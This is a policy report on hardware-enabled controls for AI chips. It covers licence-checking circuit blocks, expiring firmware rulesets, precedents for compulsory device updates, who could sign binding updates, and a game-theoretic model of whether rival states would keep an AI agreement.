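1. A random number generator produces the number that the next licence must match. One published design needs only about 70 transistors.
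2. A signature checker confirms that the licence is genuine. It takes up most of the block, although engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates.
3. A counter holds the remaining allowance. It starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the block needs no permanent memory for old licences.
4. A small piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that directs data, works only while the counter is above zero.

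The signature checker uses a public key that the manufacturer wires into the circuit. A public key is not secret, so the block holds nothing worth stealing. But nobody can replace the key after manufacture. If governments later gave another body the power to issue licences, that body would need the original private key. Nor could anyone repair a flaw in the signature method on chips already sold.

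Petrie proposes addressing such flaws by mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use different signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number generator with a permanent count of used licences, which would need about 2,000 antifuses to cover five years of daily licences. Another type would use no cryptography and check that a licence contained the right selection from a long list of secret bits.

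Petrie estimates that a standard block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against electrical interference and information leaks, because similar protection in bank cards has required extra space, power and design work. Even if each block were five times larger, 10,000 would take up only about 2.5% of the chip, and a designer could use fewer. The extra power and design work may be harder to accommodate.

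The proposal is still only a design. Petrie used circuit sizes published by other engineers and analysed possible attacks, but reported no prototype or test. Someone would still have to fit the blocks into a real chip, confirm that every route for data passes through several of them, and build the system that carries random numbers out of the chip and licences into it. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *James Petrie* lists building off-switches for AI chips among his current projects.

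The blocks alone would also not make updates compulsory, because they check for permission to run and their licences specify no minimum firmware version. To force operators to install version 6, the issuer would have to require an attestation report showing version 6 before signing each licence. Petrie leaves licences limited to approved models or workloads to future work.

### Firmware, add-on or built-in

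| Design | Security | Time to deploy | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Limited to the protections already on the chip | Within a year at best, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | The manufacturer, which has to sign the firmware |
| Add-on hardware | Can have its own processor and enclosure, but is easier to separate from the chip | Sooner than built-in hardware, and possible on existing chips | Possibly only outside firms and data-centre owners |
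| Built-in hardware | Hardest to remove, because its signals stay inside the chip | One to four years to reach all leading designs, by Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate | Every major chip designer |

The time for built-in hardware doesn't include the additional years before older chips fall out of use. Software alone would be quicker than any of these, but it can only record past work.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an add-on. It carries data between servers, so a version with a guarantee processor could monitor or block large jobs that many machines share. Some data-centre companies already install their own cards, though replacing their existing network and encryption systems would be expensive. Work within one server or rack need not pass through the card. A management module would be easier to replace, but its readings would be less reliable because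 it is not on the main data path.

An add-on's processor could also be simple enough for its makers to publish the full design, which would help foreign governments trust it. Outsiders would find it harder to check firmware on a secret chip design. But someone has to attach the add-on after the chip leaves the factory, and smugglers could divert chips before then. A built-in processor avoids this because the manufacturer makes it together with the chip.

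Operators and manufacturers would also consider the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that an increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, about 5% if regulations required it, and perhaps 20% with strong political support.

Governments could start before the most secure version is ready. Petrie's 2024 plan was to begin with firmware and later move to built-in hardware that accepts the same licences, so regulators and operators could keep the same approval process. Until the new hardware arrived, the expiry dates would depend on protections that Nvidia built to keep cloud customers' data private.

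## What happened when makers of other devices made updates compulsory?

Pressure to update has worked best on devices that are of little use without the maker or a network company, and has been weaker where owners needed nothing more from either. Compulsory updates have also done harm. In July 2024, a faulty security update that customers could not postpone crashed about 8.5 million computers.

Of the five cases below, only Samsung's includes a figure for how many owners complied. All five made the news because they were unusual in some way, so they can't show how often compulsory updates succeed.

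| Case | Who could refuse | Cost of refusing | Known compliance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Spark drone, 2017 | Owners | The drone would not take off | Not known | Owners of working drones objected, and DJI did not name the fault |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | Phone networks, and owners who avoided the update | On Verizon, loss of ordinary outgoing calls | 97% response to the US recall | Verizon at first refused to deliver the update |
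| Sony PlayStation 3, 2010 | Owners | Online services and newer games | Not known | Owners sued over the lost function |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, 2021 | Owners of cards already sold | Improvements in later drivers | Not known | Nvidia released a driver without the full limit |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | Nobody whose computer was online | No option to refuse | Not applicable | The update crashed the computers |

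### DJI's deadline for drone owners

On 21 August 2017, the Chinese company DJI released new firmware for the Spark, a small camera drone. Owners had until 1 September to update both the aircraft and its battery, and a drone that had not been updated by then would not take off (DJI, 2017). The company gave flight safety as its reason and mentioned better management of battery power, but did not name the fault behind the deadline. Fortune (2017) reported that DJI had earlier described a bug affecting only a small number of drones.

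Spark owners commenting on DJI's announcement disagreed about the deadline. Some welcomed it because the drones had been falling out of the sky. One had three that worked perfectly and didn't want to update them. Others thought DJI should explain the fault before forcing them to accept the repair. Operators of AI chips would probably demand an explanation too, but the parties who sign a ruleset would have more reason than DJI to withhold one, since describing a security hole would show unwilling operators how to exploit it until their old version expired.

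DJI also did not explain how it would enforce the deadline. A new deadline can affect a drone that has already been sold only if the drone's firmware, or other software it needs, can receive it. One owner guessed that DJI would use the phone app that controls the drone. Another asked what would happen to someone who never used the app or went online. An AI chip's operator could also avoid a newly announced deadline by staying offline, but not one already written into the installed ruleset.

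### Samsung's recall and the phone networks

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because its batteries could catch fire. Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports worldwide sales of 3 million phones. In the United States, the company increased the pressure on owners in stages. By early November, owners there had exchanged nearly 85% of the phones. Samsung then announced an update that would limit the battery's charge to 60% and display a reminder whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.

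By 9 December, more than 93% of the phones had been returned. Samsung (2016) announced a second update that would stop the remaining phones from charging at all and from working as mobile devices. Distribution would begin on 19 December and take up to 30 days.

Samsung relied on the phone networks to deliver this update. Verizon, the largest in the country, at first declined because it was worried about customers who had no other phone to switch to (Fortune, 2016). It changed its mind on 15 December (Pressman, 2016), but held the update back until 5 January so that customers could reach their families and the emergency services over the holidays (Verizon, 2016). Three other networks set dates from 27 December to 8 January (MacRumors, 2016).

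Even then, thousands of Verizon customers were still using the Galaxy Note 7 in mid-January, according to *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman 2017). Verizon decided to redirect all their outgoing calls, except emergency calls, to customer service. It also warned that it might bill them for the full price of the phone, because they had already received a refund.

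A week later, the chairman of the American consumer safety regulator put the response to the recall at 97% and contrasted it with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" response to many other recalls (Kaye, 2017, *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*). If Samsung's 93% and Kaye's 97% measure the same thing, more than half of the remaining owners complied within seven weeks. The disabling update can't explain the whole response, because owners were also offered refunds and a credit of up to $100, and were warned repeatedly. Most had returned their phones before Samsung first restricted charging.

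Verizon's first refusal shows that a company between the maker and the owner may block an update for a defensible reason. A cloud company could similarly object to a lockdown that would stop chips a hospital was using. An expiry date already on the chip would prevent the company from blocking the restriction, but the objection would still apply.

Verizon could later pressure the holdouts because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip can keep training a model with no outside connection, so no company can pressure its operator in the same way.

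### Sony's choice for PlayStation owners

Early versions of Sony's PlayStation 3 let owners install another operating system, such as Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update on 1 April would remove this function because of security concerns. Owners could keep the function by refusing the update, but would lose access to Sony's online network, including online play and chat. They would also be unable to play games and Blu-ray films that required the new version, or copyright-protected videos stored on a media server.

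People who mainly played games online lost a lot by refusing Sony's update, but the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which was building a supercomputer out of PlayStations, lost almost nothing at first. Its consoles did not connect to Sony's network and did not need the new firmware, according to Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support*. Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, announced that the laboratory's Condor Cluster would open on 1 December 2010, eight months after Sony withdrew Linux support. The cluster contained 1,716 consoles, according to Graham (2010) in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*.

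The laboratory's difficulty was with repairs. Shacknews' *Sony's Removal of PS3 Linux Support Hurts Air Force* reported that any console the laboratory sent to Sony would come back with the latest firmware and would no longer run Linux. A manufacturer of AI chips could likewise install the current ruleset on every chip it repaired or replaced. An operator who refused updates would then lose chips as they broke down, but this would take years, and the operator could delay it further with a stock of spares.

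Owners who had bought the console partly for this function sued Sony. Fortune (2016) reports that both sides estimated the number of affected owners at about 10 million. In June 2018, more than eight years after the update, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to a settlement in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement* gives its value as $3.75 million, or less than 40 cents per affected owner.

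### Nvidia's accidental release

In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant performing huge numbers of calculations in return for new coins. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would roughly halve the mining speed of its new RTX 3060 card to leave more cards for people who wanted them for games. The limit depended on the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it. The driver looked for signs of Ethereum mining and slowed it down.

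Less than a month after the card went on sale, Nvidia gave developers and testers a new driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the mining limit. The card checks signatures to keep out altered drivers, but it accepted this one because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many people already had copies. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely and earn about $5 a day per card.

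The damage was only partial because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and it still contained other checks for typical mining machines.

If each driver had expired after a month, miners would have had to give up version 470.05 when its month ended. If an AI ruleset were released by mistake without its training cap, expiry would likewise limit how long operators could use it. Requiring several signatures would help prevent such a release if the other signers tested the ruleset themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's tests.

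At the end of April, Nvidia released a repaired driver, version 466.27, and made it compulsory for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. Owners of earlier cards could keep the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in the new cards so that they would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware rejected older drivers. In May, Nvidia extended the mining limit to three more models, but again only to newly made cards, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

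The repaired driver, 466.27, was newer than the faulty 470.05 but had a lower number, because Nvidia develops several numbered series at once. A check for "466.27 or higher" would therefore have let the faulty driver through. An AI chip's version counter would avoid this if its numbers followed the order of release, whatever the releases were called.

Miners eventually found ways around most or all of the limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. Soon afterwards, a user reported that Nvidia's latest drivers no longer applied the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*.

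### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software monitors business computers for signs of attack. Customers could run the latest version of the sensor, the part of Falcon installed on each computer, or stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out separate files with instructions for detecting new kinds of attack, and customers could not delay these by choosing an older version of the sensor, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains.

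At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that made Windows crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run essential services, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

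The file required the sensor to check 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a sensor version released in February. Tests missed it because the test files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it. Four earlier sets of instructions had worked for the same reason. Staying a version or two behind offered little protection, since every Windows version of the sensor from February onwards had the fault.

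CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data, not program code. A new ruleset for an AI chip might also change only a number in a settings file, such as a training cap. The new number could still stop the chip by exposing a hidden firmware fault, so even small changes need testing on real chips.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone had to go to each crashed computer. About 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

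Tully and colleagues repeatedly checked from outside whether the internet systems of 2,232 American hospitals responded, and detected disruption at 759 of the hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing health records, scans and fetal monitors. Among outages timed by scanning hospitals' internet addresses, about 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers could not tell from these checks whether staff had found other ways to work, or whether any patients came to harm.

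After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and gave customers control over when and where to install them. An expiring ruleset allows both precautions if the signers finish the next version early enough. In the earlier example, they sign version 6 two months before version 5 expires. An operator could then try version 6 on 1% of its chips before raising any version counters, and return to version 5 if those chips crashed.

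An urgent repair would leave less time for a trial. If the signers discovered a serious security hole a week before version 5 expired, they would have to either rush out a fix or postpone the expiry of a version they knew was unsafe.

A fault like CrowdStrike's could also be harder to repair on AI chips. Technicians could fix the crashed computers by hand, but a sealed chip may be designed to destroy itself if anyone opens it. Such a chip would need a separate recovery program that can accept signed repairs even when the main firmware has failed.

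### How data-centre chips differ

In a phone recall, 97% compliance is an excellent result because each remaining owner keeps just one dangerous phone, but an AI operator can use all the chips it hasn't updated together. If an operator with 100,000 H100s updated 97% of them, the other 3,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 96 days at 40% of peak speed.

Phone and drone owners also decide separately, and many will accept an update just because the device offers it, whereas a data-centre operator can make one decision for all its chips. The Air Force laboratory, which is the closest example to such an operator, kept the old firmware because it had a use for the function Sony wanted to remove and didn't need Sony's online services.

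AI developers may also have stronger reasons to refuse an update. Samsung's customers could return a phone that was a fire hazard and get a refund, while an AI developer who accepts a lower cap may have to abandon a training run that has already taken months. Miners got around Nvidia's limit to gain a few dollars per card per day. A large company or a state could make a much greater effort, including physical attacks on the hardware that few consumers would attempt.

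Regulators would have some advantages, however, over Samsung and Verizon, which could not visit the thousands of people who had kept their phones. Inspectors can visit the known data centres of large companies, and those companies employ engineers who can test a new release on a few racks before installing it everywhere.

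## Who should issue binding updates, and would rival states accept them?

For chips used within one country, a single regulator or manufacturer could issue binding updates. Rival states would probably each demand a veto to stop others from imposing hostile rules on their chips. But if every state has a veto, the state least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. A simple game-theoretic model suggests that an agreement based only on reporting might hold better than one with compulsory rules, provided neither side values winning an AI race much more than the existing balance of power.

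### A single issuer

Petrie and colleagues describe a range of parties who might control a flexHEG device's ruleset, from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner who controls the rules can also withdraw them, so the owner's signature alone can't make an update binding.

A regulator or manufacturer acting alone could publish an urgent repair without waiting for other signers to agree. Courts and elections may limit how a regulator uses this power at home, but they give foreign operators much less protection. If Nvidia alone signed compulsory rulesets, the American government might order it to add a rule or withhold the next version, and a foreign operator would have to comply or lose the use of its chips.

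### Unanimous approvers

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign each new ruleset. The manufacturer would write the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could share one approver position, which would give them a reason to join.

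Requiring unanimity makes it hard for any group to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also means a restriction takes effect only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it. Suppose three approvers would accept training caps as low as 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The lowest cap all three would accept is 10²⁶. Adding a fourth approver could raise that figure but not lower it.

Larger groups also reach unanimity less often. If each approver had an independent 80% chance of supporting a proposal, three approvers would all support it about 51% of the time, but nine would only about 13% of the time. If only six of the nine had to approve, the proposal would pass about 91% of the time. Real states influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity becomes difficult as a group grows.

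### Voting

In a *k*-of-*n* vote, a ruleset passes if it receives at least *k* of the *n* votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get a vote too.

Suppose A has four votes, B has three, C has two, and a bloc of smaller states, D, has one. As with jointly signed licences, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which here is 11 − *k*.

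| Votes required | Votes needed to block | Who can block alone | Can B, C and D outvote A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | Nobody | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | A | No |
| 8 | 3 | A and B | No |
| 9 | 2 | A, B and C | No |
| 10 | 1 | Everyone | No |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes needed to block a ruleset as *n* − *k*, but that is one vote too few. If a ruleset needs seven of ten votes and three voters oppose it, the other seven can still pass it.

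Suppose A wants to keep the cap at 10²⁶ operations and the others want to lower it to 10²⁵. If six votes are enough, the others can lower it without A's consent. But they could also vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly A uses, or threaten to unless A shares its technology. Requiring seven votes protects A from this abuse, but also lets A keep the higher cap for as long as it likes.

The paper therefore expects major states to negotiate for enough votes to block new rules, so that new rules would in effect need their approval. It also suggests that they might accept less, because a supermajority could then restrain a state that was becoming dangerously powerful, and governments might welcome this if none of them knew which state that would be. A state that already leads in AI would have more reason to expect that the others might want to restrain it.

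If the current rules are set to expire and there is no extension or baseline ruleset, a state that vetoes new rules by refusing to sign them eventually stops every chip. The paper considers whether this might be desirable, since AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major state. It suggests this would be more workable if the veto covered only chips used for AI research, and chips that serve finished models to customers could fall back to a baseline.

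### Limits on future rules

States that fear being outvoted might accept a vote more readily if the device limited what later rulesets could contain. The device would check each new ruleset against these limits and reject any that broke them, even if every approver had signed it.

A device can easily check that a new cap is no lower than 10²⁵ operations, but it would have trouble applying a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states, which is the paper's example of a limit that is hard to express in code. A ruleset might slow down every chip with more than a certain amount of memory. It would be worded the same for all states but would harm only state A if nobody else used such chips.

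A loosening-only rule, under which later rulesets may permit more but never less, may be easier to implement. If the ruleset is a single number, the device only has to compare the new number with the old one. A device with a cap of 10²⁶ operations would accept a new cap of 3 × 10²⁶ and reject one of 10²⁵. Rules written as program code are harder to compare, because no general method can establish whether one program permits everything that another does. Designers would therefore have to keep the rules in a simple format.

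If updating is voluntary, updates will mostly loosen the rules even without a check that blocks tighter ones, because operators will install versions that give them more freedom and decline those that give them less. But unlike with such a check, an operator might accept a new reporting duty if the same update also raised the cap. Operators would also make different choices, so chips of the same model could end up with different rules.

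### The right to refuse

If updates are compulsory, an operator has to trust everyone who may control the signing keys during the chip's life. An operator that can refuse updates only has to accept the rules in force when it buys the chip, because nobody can force later changes on it by threatening a lockdown.

The drawback is that regulators could not start with a permissive ruleset and tighten it as evidence accumulated. They also could not add new kinds of control later, such as operating licences for individual chips.

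Operators could also decline security repairs, and a strict check that allows only updates that loosen the rules might block some repairs. If a fault lets operators exceed the training cap, repairing it stops them from doing something they can do in practice, although the rules never allowed it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case where a loosening-only rule might still make sense. A serious accident could convince governments that advanced AI is dangerous while leaving them unsure how dangerous. They might pause frontier research and ban all computations above a moderate size on new chips, then permit particular kinds of work as they learned more. The first restricted chips would go to data centres that only run approved models. Research could move to the new chips once the rules allowed it.

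This plan depends on regulators setting strict enough limits at the start to account for later improvements in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve after three years what had previously required 8 × 10²⁵, and regulators who had permitted runs of that smaller size could not withdraw permission. The paper points out that older chips without restrictions would cause the same problem. In the first years they would make up almost all of the world's computing power, so buyers would also have little reason to choose restricted chips unless governments required them.

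### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling it in China. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also cited American lawmakers' proposals to require tracking.

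The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

Nvidia then publicly rejected kill switches, arguing that any built-in means of disabling a chip would be a permanent weakness that users couldn't remove. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read users' messages. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government later abandoned it. Nvidia said it supports monitoring and security updates made with the user's knowledge and consent. Compulsory updates would remove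 part of that consent.

Much of Nvidia's argument concerns remote and secret control. An expiring ruleset differs because its end date is public and nobody sends the chip a signal. But whoever signs the next ruleset can still stop the chips by withholding it. If Nvidia or the American government held the only signing key, a Chinese operator would have good reason to see the expiry mechanism as a kill switch, even if the designers had documented it openly.

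The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the location checks proposed in that US bill are not a kill switch, because a chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it to a forbidden country. Supporters of compulsory updates cannot make the same argument about a device that stops when its ruleset expires.

The organisation also says the bill forbids kill switches, but a draft of the bill, Huizenga (2025), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, does not clearly prohibit the Secretary of Commerce from demanding a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. It only says that the Secretary is not required to demand one. The draft also orders a study of further security mechanisms, and the Secretary would have to require any improvements the study identified. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create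 New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that these mechanisms could include ones that slow chips down or disable them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

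### Can an open, shared design answer the objection?

Supporters of flexHEG accept that a device with enforcement could stop a chip, but they want to prevent any state from doing this secretly or on its own. Several states would have to sign each ruleset, and outside experts could examine the complete design. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Petrie's security goals for an embedded off-switch similarly include preventing anyone from using it to block legitimate work, but the paper leaves open who should authorise chips.

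A published design can still contain hidden weaknesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards. A joint design team could reduce this risk by making its members justify every choice to experts from rival states. According to the paper, this is especially important for the tamper-protected enclosure, because engineers have fewer ways to verify a physical barrier than to verify software.

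If rivals could not agree on one design, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A hidden function in one processor could not then loosen the rules or leak data without causing a mismatch. The blocs could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. According to the paper, buyers might tolerate security costs rising from 5% to 10%.

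This arrangement protects better against secret permission than against secret shutdown. If either bloc made its processor give a wrong output, the device would lock down. A bloc that wanted to disable its rival's chips might therefore need to corrupt only its own processor.

The states would also have to check that factories followed the agreed design. They could assign finished devices to buyers at random, which would prevent a saboteur from sending a faulty batch to a chosen customer. Inspectors could take apart one device in every thousand, giving them a 63% chance of examining at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered.

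Ansari identifies the guarantee processor as a single point of failure, and Nvidia objects to kill switches partly for the same reason. A second processor would help only if it did not have the same fault.

Even if the devices worked perfectly, joining would be a political choice. A state that joined would give other states some power over its computing, and its vote or veto would be its main protection. If the devices only reported on their use, the state could refuse an unreasonable request and keep computing.

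### When would states keep an agreement?

Onni Aarne and James Petrie analyse this choice with a model of two rival states in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Both states have agreed to limit AI development, and each must decide whether to comply or secretly break the agreement. Once the other side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model uses four quantities:

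- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation. The model sets it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. A value of 1.5 means that a state would value winning one and a half times as much as continued cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.
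- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement and the race does not end in catastrophe.

Losing the race has a value of zero, the same as a catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement first if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The left side is the expected value of breaking the agreement, and the right side is the value of keeping it. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so a state would gain by cheating only if its chance of winning were above 1/1.35, or about 74%. If U(W) rises to 2, a chance above 56% is enough.

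| U(W) | P(doom) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Two equal rivals that start racing at the same moment each have a 50% chance of winning. If the threshold is below 0.5, even instant detection cannot make the agreement stable. With P(doom) at 0.1, the threshold falls below 0.5 once U(W) exceeds about 2.2.

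A high enough P(doom) makes cheating unprofitable even for a state that is certain to win. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U(W), but the formula gives 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is one third instead of two thirds, so the model is more favourable to agreement than the paper states. It is less favourable whenever U(W) is above 2.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The value chosen for U(W) largely determines the result. The paper estimates it at between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 for states that mainly want to keep what they have. The paper uses 1.5 as a compromise and acknowledges that breaking the agreement becomes very tempting at 2 or above.

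The evidence for P(doom) is also indirect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that figure because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race and may have left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between major powers. But governments would act on their own estimates. A government that saw no risk of catastrophe and set U(W) at 2 would cheat if it had any advantage, and one such government is enough to break an agreement.

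The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and makes agreements look more stable than they are. If losing the race had a value of 0.5, the 74% threshold would fall to about 61%. If U(W) were also 2, the threshold would fall to about 41%, and even equal rivals would have a reason to cheat.

A state may also break an agreement because it suspects that its rival already has. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both sides only if each can rely on the other. Suppose the original values hold and the first state to cheat has a 70% chance of winning. A state then does better by complying if its rival complies, but it has only a 30% chance of winning if it complies while its rival cheats. If the two states would have equal chances when both cheat, a state should comply only if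 it thinks its rival is less than about 17% likely to be cheating. This limit rises to about 58% if cheating first gives only a 60% chance of winning. Quick, reliable reports would make cheating less useful and reassure states that their rivals are complying.

Real violations would also vary in seriousness. A state might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways to bypass the chips, and its rival might not want to abandon the whole agreement in response. The model allows only full compliance or complete collapse, so it cannot show how states would deal with gradual cheating.

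### Reporting or forced compliance?

Under an agreement based on reporting, states keep unrestricted chips and can respond quickly to a violation, which keeps P(W|D) close to 0.5. If it were 0.55, the expected value of cheating would be about 0.74 with the original figures, and 0.99 if U(W) were 2. The agreement would be stable in both cases, but only barely in the second.

Those chips would also make a sudden race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. In the model, this higher P(doom) makes the agreement more stable because states have more to lose by breaking it. But the stability condition measures only the temptation to cheat. An agreement can satisfy it and still be the more dangerous choice, because the race would be worse if a state cheated anyway.

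Compulsory rules would prevent such a sudden race as long as the devices worked. A state could still withdraw by making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give the others warning. Weaker states might value this protection most. Without it, a state that was militarily strong but falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it.

If one state found a way around the rules, however, its rivals' chips would remain restricted. A software flaw might free many of that state's chips at once. The state could also refuse to sign a new ruleset that loosened the restrictions on everyone else. If this raised P(W|D) to 0.8, the expected value of cheating would be 1.08 with the original figures and 1.44 with U(W) at 2, so neither agreement would be stable.

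Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting would probably be more stable if it adequately addressed the risks that led to the agreement and no violator could gain a decisive advantage before others responded. Their comparison may underrate compulsory rules because, in the model, a state can cheat whenever it wants. If enforcement worked, a state would first have to find a flaw, and it might be caught trying.

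A state that is already ahead may not want to join either kind of agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning the race, the expected value of racing is again 1.08, slightly more than that of cooperating. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other state offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it. The weaker state would have a strong reason to offer them, because its expected value in a race would be only 0.27.

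## What can law and sales contracts do about chips already in use?

Law and sales contracts can give an operator a reason to install the first update that contains an expiry mechanism. A chip sold without one will run its old firmware indefinitely, so the penalty for refusing the update has to come from outside the chip, such as a fine, a rejected purchase or a lost warranty. These penalties work best on companies that a regulator can inspect and that want to buy more chips. The American measures of late 2026 mostly concern where chips are, not which rules the chips apply.

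Outside pressure might have to succeed only once for each chip. If the first update adds an expiry date and the version counter then rises, the operator cannot return to the earlier version, and the chip will enforce later updates itself. Without an expiry date, a regulator would have to overcome the operator's reluctance at every rule change. Because the first installation commits operators to later updates, they have the most reason to resist it.

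### Waiting for new chips

Governments could leave old chips alone and require the mechanism only in new ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins active work on the hardware. They allow one to four years for all the leading chip designs to include it, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

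The design time is a rough guess, since Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. The replacement time is based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's installed computing power and assumes that the total keeps growing quickly. Old chips lose importance largely because new ones outnumber and outperform them. If the world's computing power doubled every year, today's chips would supply an eighth of it after three years, or after six years if it doubled every two. Petrie and Aarne doubt that current growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

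Displaced chips also still work: an operator with 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and will still be able to in 2034 if the chips survive. The estimate is therefore more useful for rules about the most advanced models than for a fixed cap. If better algorithms make a 10²⁵ run more dangerous over time, the old chips become more of a problem even as their share of the total shrinks.

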